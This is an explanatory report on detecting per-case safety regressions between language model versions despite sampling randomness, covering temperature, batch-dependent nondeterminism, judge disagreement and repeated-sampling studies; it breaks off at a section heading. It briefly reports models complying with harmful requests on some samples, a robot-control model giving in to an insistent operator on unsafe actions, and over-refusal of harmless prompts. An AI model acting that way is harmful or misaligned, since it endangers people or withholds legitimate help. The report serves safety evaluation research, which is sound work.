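# Measuring per-case safety reversals between model versions despite sampling randomness

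## What is a per-case safety reversal, and why can one run not show it?

Developers often replace large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt, with new versions. Anthropic's *migration guide*, for example, covers moves between four successive versions of Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5). To check that a new version is safe, an evaluator typically gives it and its predecessor the same fixed set of test prompts, and a judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) labels each answer safe or unsafe. The usual summary is one figure per version, such as the percentage of unsafe answers. That figure can hide a per-case safety reversal, in which the old version usually handled a particular prompt safely and the new version usually does not.

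Suppose an evaluator asks the old version how to make chlorine gas at home, and it declines. The evaluator then puts the same question to the new version, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and settings, and gets a recipe. The prompt and its fixed set-up together make one case. One answer from each version isn't enough to show that the update caused the change, because either version might have answered differently if asked again.

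### Why one prompt gets different answers

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is. As Real Python explains, the software divides the logits by T before the softmax, so the probability of a token with logit z is proportional to exp(z/T).

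For example, suppose the reply to the chlorine question can open with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is 2.2 higher. At T = 1, which the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes as the neutral setting, "Sorry" has a probability of about 90% and "Sure" about 10%. Raising T to 2 changes these to 75% and 25%, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A real answer takes hundreds of draws, each depending on the tokens before it, so an early "Sure" can change the rest of the answer.

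Evaluators cannot always lower the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions accept only the default value. Anthropic warns that even on earlier versions, a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

The same version can therefore answer a case differently each time, so each version has an unsafe rate, q, on that case, which is the probability that the judge will label a fresh answer unsafe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that a single output gives only a yes or a no, even though the underlying probability is continuous. Many of their queries had rates above zero but below 1%, and some prompts that a model usually refused still occasionally produced useful instructions.

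In other cases, the answers are much more mixed. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers to one request for harmful instructions, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). The judge labelled 3 answers as refusals, 9 as partial answers and 8 as full compliance. Because Larsen pooled the temperatures, 8 in 20 is not the unsafe rate of any one set-up. Still, an evaluator who had asked only once could have got any of the three verdicts.

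### Flips, regressions and reversals

An observed flip is a case whose label differs between two runs, whatever the cause. A regression is a rise in the case's underlying unsafe rate, q, from the old version to the new one. A reversal is a regression in which q crosses one half, so the usual answer changes from safe to unsafe. For example, a rise from 10% to 60% is a reversal, while a rise from 2% to 30% is only a regression.

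Smaller regressions can still do a lot of harm. If the model answers a question unsafely with probability q and ten people each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe answer is 1 − (1 − q)^10. That is 18% at q = 2% and 97% at q = 30%.

Published work does not always distinguish flips from regressions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define a negative flip as a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one incorrectly, judged on one greedy answer from each, and they call these flips sample-level regressions. That label is fine for describing two recorded answers, but the two answers alone do not show whether the underlying rate of correct answers changed.

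If an update has no effect on a case, both versions have the same unsafe rate q. If their two answers are also independent, the old version's answer is safe with probability 1 − q and the new version's is unsafe with probability q, so the chance of a safe-to-unsafe flip is q(1 − q). A flip in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the chance of any flip is 2q(1 − q).

| Unsafe rate q, same in both versions | Safe-to-unsafe flip, q(1 − q) | Any flip, 2q(1 − q) |
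|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 30% | 21% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |

With 1,000 cases at q = 10%, an evaluator should expect about 90 apparent deteriorations and about 90 apparent improvements between two runs of an unchanged model. Unchanged models also vary between runs in practice, some much more than others. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs differed on 5.37% of model-query pairs overall, and on 0% to 10.88% for individual models.

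A real change may also produce no flip. If a case's unsafe rate changes from q₀ to q₁, the probability of a safe-to-unsafe flip is (1 − q₀)q₁. For the reversal from 10% to 60%, this is 54%, so a single run will not show it nearly half the time. If 50 of the 1,000 cases reverse this way and the other 950 stay at 10%, the run should show about 27 flips from the reversed cases and about 86 from the unchanged ones. A flip picked at random then has roughly a one-in-four chance of coming from a reversed case.

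*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a knowledge test. It sampled ten answers from Llama 3 and ten from Llama 3.1 to each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the results with single greedy answers. The greedy comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change over the ten samples. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. Both errors are large, although some of the mismatch must come from comparing two temperatures, and the test measured correctness rather than safety.

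Statisticians have standard terms for these risks, and applying them to the chlorine case shows how little one answer per version can establish.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. The evaluator does not know q, so the calculation must use the least favourable value, one half, at which an unchanged version gives a safe-to-unsafe flip a quarter of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.25. A single pair of answers cannot give a lower one, so it cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 that Wang (2025) gives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

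A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. After a single run, the exact 95% interval for q is 2.5% to 100% if the answer was unsafe and 0% to 97.5% if it was safe, so the two intervals overlap almost completely.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size when the change is real. An evaluator who counted every safe-to-unsafe flip as a finding would have 54% power against the reversal from 10% to 60%, but would raise false alarms on 9% of unchanged cases at q = 10%. Low power also makes it less reassuring to find no difference. Singh (2026) stresses in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that such a result is not evidence of equivalence, because a small enough evaluation detects nothing.

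### Three questions about an update

"Did the new version get worse?" can mean at least three things: whether a particular case changed, how many cases changed, or whether the average changed. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

A case has changed if its unsafe rate differs between the two versions, and only repeated answers to that case from both versions can show whether it does. Repetition is necessary because a model's answers to the same question vary, which Wang calls prediction noise.

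An evaluator may be able to estimate how many cases in a collection changed without being able to identify which ones. The obvious first step is to count flips, meaning cases where the two versions gave different outcomes. The drift statistic in *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, is the probability that a request gets a different outcome from two consecutive versions, such as an answer from one and a refusal from the other. A nonzero value is not in itself a failure, since some changes are improvements, but it helps evaluators find requests that need inspection. However, a raw count of flips includes both cases that changed and cases where the outcomes differed only because of sampling randomness.

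Whether the average changed is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because the noise in individual cases partly cancels over a large collection, so one answer per case can be enough. Generalizing to prompts outside the collection adds a different uncertainty, which Wang calls data noise. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, with no randomness in either. Their differences on those questions are certain, but the second model is not reliably better, because another equally good set of 100 questions could easily move a score by five.

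A two-by-two table shows how the average can stay the same while individual cases change labels. The table uses invented numbers for 200 cases, with one answer per case from each version.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Old version unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Each version gave unsafe answers to 30 cases, or 15%, so a report of averages would show no change. But 40 cases, called discordant pairs in statistics, received different labels under the two versions. An evaluator can't tell from the table whether the update repaired 20 cases and broke 20 others or had no effect. Even with no effect, the expected counts would be exactly those in the table if 90 of the cases had an unsafe rate of one third under both versions and the remaining 110 were always safe.

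In real data, average scores often stay level while individual answers flip between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, described such flips in compressed models, which are copies that take less memory and computation to run. Singh later examined 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Singh cautions that equal counts arise by chance more easily in a set that small. Compression also changes a model less than most updates do, but gains and losses cancel out in the average the same way for both.

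A change in the average score is hardly more informative about individual cases. Cacioli notes that a two-point gain could come from a small improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few, or more questions improving than getting worse. The move from Llama 3 to 3.1 seemed to follow the last pattern. The score rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse.

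### Why single cases matter in safety

A safety regression on one case can't easily be offset by gains on others, as it can on a mathematics test, where a model that loses one problem and gains two has improved. Better answers to twenty requests for mild insults don't help a person harmed by a working recipe for a poison gas. Jones and colleagues make this point about high-stakes risks, "where even a single failure can be catastrophic", and observe that deployed models face billions of queries, while a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands. One regressed test case may also represent many similar requests in use.

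Harmful change can also be concentrated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deliberately induced drift in two small models and probed several dimensions of behaviour, including self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. The change was confined to particular dimensions, and a single overall score would have missed it. That finding concerns groups of probes, but averaging can hide a change in a single case even more thoroughly.

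A version can also get worse by refusing too much. A model that refused every request would never give an unsafe answer but would be useless, so evaluators also track over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model should answer. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives an over-refusal rate of 6.62% for Llama 2 7B and 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, so an evaluation that counted only unsafe answers would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

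Refusal rates also move in different directions across developers. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models refused by default much less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more. Whether fewer refusals are an improvement depends on which requests the model has stopped refusing. Over-refusal on a single case is as random as unsafe compliance. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question one time in ten, 9% of single-run comparisons will show a false deterioration even if that rate does not change between versions.

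## How often does an unchanged model contradict itself on safety prompts?

Larsen collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four open models, as in the single-request example above. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The prompts came from two standard test collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), and were plain requests, not jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Each model answered each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance (limited information with caveats) or full compliance.

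Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's answers that received the most common label. It is 1 if all 20 answers have the same label, and 0.45 for the earlier request, whose most common label covered 9 of the 20. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 answers have the same label. Larsen's second measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts whose answers did not all receive the same label.

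The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The single-temperature columns use five answers per prompt instead of 20.

| Model | Flip rate, all 20 answers | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Unstable prompts, all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% |
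| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped at least once, but only 7% to 12% were unstable. Most of the prompts that flipped therefore had a clear usual answer and a few exceptions. Temperature made the largest difference for Llama 3.1 8B, whose flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate hardly changed at temperatures above 0.3.

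More flipping did not mean more compliance. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, and Larsen suggests this may be because the answers become less coherent. Some prompts flipped even at temperature zero, though other studies differ on how common this is. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful prompts to two models five times each and found no newly unsafe labels (*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), however, reports a flip rate of 1.0% to 4.3% between repeated greedy runs.

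### Why the flip rate grows with the number of answers

A flip rate means little without the number of answers sampled per case. If the judge labels each answer either safe or unsafe, and a case has an unsafe rate of q, the chance that n independent answers do not all get the same label is 1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n. For two answers, this equals 2q(1 − q), as in the previous section. The chance rises with each additional answer.

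| Unsafe rate q | 2 answers | 5 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 88% |

Almost every case with an unsafe rate above 0% and below 100% will flip if the model answers it enough times. So Larsen's headline range of 18% to 28% is not the share of cases that would change label between two ordinary runs of a test.

Larsen's figures also give a rough estimate of how often two answers to the same prompt get different labels. Five answers form ten pairs. If one answer's label differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree, and if the labels split three to two, six pairs disagree. Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 had a flip rate of 23.6% and an average index of 0.926, which together imply that two answers to the same prompt get different labels 12% to 14% of the time. At temperature zero, the same calculation gives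 just under 3%. An evaluator who ran this model twice on 1,000 such prompts at temperature 1.0, with Larsen's three labels and the same judge, should expect well over 100 labels to change even without a model update.

The 20-answer figures also pool four temperatures, so a developer who serves a model at a fixed temperature should look at the column for that temperature.

### How well one answer represents a case

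Larsen also estimated how often a single answer's label would match the majority label, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. A single answer matched the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. It matched the majority of the five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0.

These percentages somewhat overstate how reliable a single answer is, because that answer also counts toward the majority it is compared with. The chance that an answer drawn from a set matches the set's most common label is the Safety Stability Index, and in a small set the index tends to overstate how dominant the usual label is. Easy cases also raise the average. With this judge, 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, so any single answer matched the majority. Another 14.3% were unstable, and for those a single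 answer matched the majority at most three times in four.

Larsen recommends taking one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at 0.3, and more above that, since three answers at 1.0 matched the five-answer majority only 94.8% of the time. This advice is about finding a case's usual label, which is easier than finding a regression. An evaluator could identify the majority label correctly for both versions and still miss a rise in the unsafe rate from 2% to 30%, because the majority label would be "safe" for both.

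### Which prompts flip, and who is judging

Instability varied widely by type of request. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Larsen attributes the difference to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it less obvious whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm. Keyword sorting is crude, so the order of the categories is more reliable than the exact percentages. The concentration in copyright requests makes the overall flip rate less worrying, because a model that sometimes supplies a few lines of a protected text and sometimes declines is inconsistent but isn't putting anyone in danger.

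Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between the stability index and compliance from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen takes this to mean that models are less consistent on borderline requests. That may well be right, but some of the correlation follows from arithmetic alone. When a model refuses most requests, a prompt that it sometimes answers must have mixed labels, and the labels become more evenly mixed as compliance approaches one half.

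The model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. For these 454, Larsen calculated how many times a person would have to repeat the request to get a compliant answer. The median was two, which means that in half of these combinations the model complied at least half the time. Many of them are therefore requests that the model usually answers, and a single run would probably have caught them.

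The choice of labels also affects the flip rate. A change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, even when the partial answer contains nothing dangerous. Larsen repeated the analysis with two labels, and the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and to 11.4%, or about one prompt in nine, when they counted as safe. The 11.4% figure is closer to what most people would mean by a model contradicting itself on safety.

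The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the same answers. On the two models that both judges labelled, they agreed on 89.1% of answers. Since most answers are refusals, two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude labelled 940 answers as full compliance that the Llama judge had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times.

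### Estimating a failure probability for each case

A flip rate shows whether a case's result varies, but not how often the case fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates the failure rate directly. Its method is named after the stress tests that engineers run on electronics, using heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. The evaluator repeats each prompt many times and applies stress by raising the sampling temperature.

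Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial, so if k of N answers fail, the estimated failure probability is k/N. This estimates the unsafe rate q, except that Broadwater's definition of failure is broader than "unsafe", as explained below.

After calibrating the method on one small model, Broadwater compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. To imitate ordinary practice, Broadwater took three answers per prompt at temperature zero. The stress test then used 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

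A hundred answers give a much more precise estimate of a case's failure probability than three. The exact 95% interval for that probability runs from 0% to 71% if all three answers are safe, and from 0% to 3.6% if all 100 are. Both intervals assume the answers are independent, which is doubtful at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draws. Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the true uncertainty larger. The extra answers cost little. For a set of 225 prompts, Broadwater puts the cost per model at about $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50.

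Under the three-answer protocol, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides real differences in reliability.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because scoring 100 answers per prompt instead of three makes the average less noisy but does not systematically lower it. The three-answer protocol gave full marks for a safe answer, half marks for one that failed to refuse clearly and none for a harmful or incoherent one. Applying those marks to the labels from the 100-answer evaluation gives Gemma about 0.88, compared with 0.978 under the three-answer protocol, and GPT-OSS-20B 0.92, compared with 0.989. With the same prompts and temperature, chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, so some other difference between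 the evaluations probably contributed.

The chance of seeing at least one failure does grow with the number of answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the method, reports no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model combinations when each had three answers. In the fuller study, the share of prompts without a failure was lower for every model under the stress test. This result is more useful for comparing versions, because a case with three safe answers may still have a substantial unsafe rate.

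The definition of failure also changes the comparison between the two models considerably. Broadwater counts incoherent text as a failure, along with any answer to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal, even if it gives no harmful help. These are the failure rates at temperature zero under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
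| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse on every definition, but how much worse depends on the definition. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is not usually a safety problem. Temperature had less effect here than in Larsen's study. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, the average failure rate stayed roughly level for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. The two findings are compatible because a higher temperature can make individual answers less predictable without making the model fail more often overall.

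### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

In an earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. To see how much of this could be chance, they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so the update had clearly changed the model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes these figures as the closest published counterpart to its own same-version test.

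Both figures measure GPT-3.5's opinions at a temperature of 0.1, so they are not estimates of how often a model contradicts itself on safety. But they show that an update can change the amount of noise as well as the answers. The June version gave inconsistent answers two and a half times as often as the March version, so an evaluator who measured the noise only in March would have underestimated it in June.

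Some of the best evidence on the frontier models of 2026 comes from robot control. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which an ordinarily harmless instruction would cause damage because of something in the scene, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead. Each task came in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Every model ran each task ten times in each setting at a temperature of 1.0, and the scene stayed fixed, so the runs differed only in the model's sampling.

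Most of Alt's results are totals over the eleven tasks, but they still show some inconsistency. If a model had behaved the same way in all ten runs of every task, its number of unsafe runs would be a multiple of ten. Claude Fable 5.2's totals in the six settings were 27, 12, 23, 34, 31 and 25 out of 110, so at least one task in every setting had both safe and unsafe runs. Alt scored the simulator runs from the recorded state of the scene, so an inconsistent judge can't explain the total of 25 there. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier, with no unsafe runs out of 100 in the simulator and at most 10 in any other setting.

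A model's consistency can depend heavily on the set-up, even when the task is nominally the same. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined to light the candle in all ten runs of both chat settings and lit it in all ten runs in the simulator. When it had to write out a plan of robot commands, it lit the candle in six runs out of ten. At that rate, two single runs would disagree almost half the time.

These episodes involve several steps and an insistent operator, so they may vary more than single answers to harmful prompts. In the two settings where Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step, Alt found that it followed the original unsafe instruction in only 2 of 220 runs but gave in to the operator in another 54.

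Over-refusal varies in current models too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took benign or controversial prompts that six production models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had refused once, and asked each prompt four more times. The four repeats produced a mixture of refusals and other replies on 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts, depending on the model. This range excludes prompts that a model refused the first time and then answered in all four repeats, so it understates how often a single refusal would fail to repeat.

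## Does temperature zero or a fixed seed remove the randomness?

On a shared server, a model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws. Horace He tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

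All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### How other users' traffic changes an answer

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of digits. A machine that kept only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because the machine rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

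A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to compute each logit, using graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs run small programs called kernels, each of which carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, a kernel can keep every GPU core busy by giving each core whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

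The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different logits.

The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy answers to the same question. Where the answers diverged, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, and 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in the other. Greedy decoding therefore chose different tokens, and every later token depended on that choice. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were that close in the reply to the chlorine question, the server's traffic could determine whether the model refused.

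The randomness comes from the other requests in the batch, which an individual user can neither see nor control. He rejects, for this kind of computation, the older explanation that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same outputs.

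If the batch causes the randomness, engineers can prevent it by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a second widely used serving program, adopted the same approach.

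*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels do not produce the same results on different kinds of GPU, and presents a method that does. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve, compared with 1.7 points for a similar-sized model that does not write out long reasoning. Storing numbers in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation. The mathematics set is small, so a few changed answers can move the score a lot, but the general problem applies to any comparison of versions. If a developer changes hardware or serving software when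 it releases a new model, some greedy answers may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How often batching changes a safety label

A change in wording does not necessarily change the safety label. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies of how often batching turns a refusal into compliance or the reverse. All four used greedy decoding and small models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

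The first study ran safety and capability prompts on three models at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias, and the capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Across 31,410 scored rows, safety labels changed with the serving conditions 0.51% of the time and capability labels 0.14% of the time. In a repeat on a selected subset of prompts, the rates were 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for capability. On these figures, batching changed safety labels three to four times as often as capability labels.

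A reviewer read 63 rows that the automatic scorer had flagged as changed and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Kadadekar estimates the corrected flip rate at about 0.16%. That is barely above the uncorrected rate for capability labels, so scoring errors may explain much of the apparent gap between the two. The estimate relies on one person's judgement, and the review could not detect changes that the scorer had missed.

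The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the safety gap disappeared. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Most safety flips went in the harmless direction, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict which models would be fragile. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a label can't flip unless the text changes. The flip rates may be too high, because they also came from an automatic scorer but didn't get the human check that sharply reduced the first study's figure.

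In the third study, Kadadekar varied what the other requests in the batch contained and found no overall effect on safety. But the study could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, nearly thirty times the corrected rate from the first study, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as batching's seems to be. Kadadekar was also able to confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 flips in the main comparisons, 28 were towards unsafe answers. This imbalance deserves a larger test, but it is the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models.

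The fourth study provides the clearest evidence of what causes the flips. Kadadekar took 55 rows that had changed label in the first study and ran them again on one type of GPU. With standard kernels, 22 of the 55 flipped. With batch-invariant kernels, none did, and no word of any answer changed. The standard kernels therefore caused those flips on that hardware and software. We can't estimate from this how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose the rows for being unstable.

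Speculative decoding, another common way to speed up a server, appears harmless at temperature zero. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no meaningful effect on safety in 48,072 samples, with no rate differing by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The study covered only two model families and one serving program, and a few individual cases could still have flipped while the overall rates stayed stable.

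Kadadekar's 0.16% is far below Larsen's result at temperature zero, where 5% to 12% of harmful prompts changed label within five answers. Larsen used larger models and counted any change among three labels, which may explain part of the difference. Kadadekar advises testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels that users will get. For an evaluator comparing two versions, that means serving both the same way.

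### A reproducible answer is still one answer

Batch-invariant kernels can make every greedy answer repeatable, but an evaluator who uses them still has only one answer from each version, which may be weak evidence of that version's unsafe rate.

For the chlorine question, suppose for simplicity that a reply opening with "Sure" always gives the recipe and one opening with "Sorry" never does. An update raises the probability of "Sure" from 5% to 40%. "Sorry" is still more probable, so both versions refuse under greedy decoding and the evaluator sees no change. But people who use the model at a temperature of 1 now get the recipe eight times as often. If another update raised the probability from 49% to 51%, the greedy answer would flip from safe to unsafe, although users would hardly notice. A greedy comparison shows whether the most probable token changed, which can be nearly unrelated to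 how much the risk changed.

The greedy answer can also differ from most sampled answers. If a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 35% and "No" 25%, it always complies under greedy decoding but refuses in 60% of sampled answers. Cacioli's greedy comparison of two Llama versions missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, which is unsurprising given this difference.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how often models still refuse under sampling when they refuse under greedy decoding. They ran 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, on seven open models, once with greedy decoding and then ten times at each of several higher temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of samples on the greedily refused prompts were still refusals. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent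 non-refusal in ten samples. An evaluator using only the greedy run would have recorded all of these prompts as refused.

These figures describe an extreme setting, since a temperature of 2.0 is far above the neutral value of 1. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so answering them is an improvement. Sampling mostly weakened refusals instead of making harmless replies harmful. Where the greedy answer was a harmless reply, Howard and colleagues found that only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples were harmful, even at 2.0.

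*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against deterministic systems altogether, on the grounds that deterministic testing systematically underestimates rare but dangerous outputs. It distinguishes identical outputs from distributional reproducibility, which means that the different possible answers keep appearing at the same rates. An evaluator of safety regressions needs distributional reproducibility, because comparing unsafe rates is meaningful only if those rates are stable. But the paper overstates its case against deterministic computation, since the underestimate comes from taking only one greedy answer. Batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic deterministic without fixing the temperature, so an evaluator can still draw a hundred different answers at a temperature of 1 and reproduce each of them later.

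Yuan and colleagues similarly advise evaluators who have the resources to sample several times at a nonzero temperature and report the average with error bars. They advise those who can run only one greedy pass to use 32-bit numbers.

### What a fixed seed does

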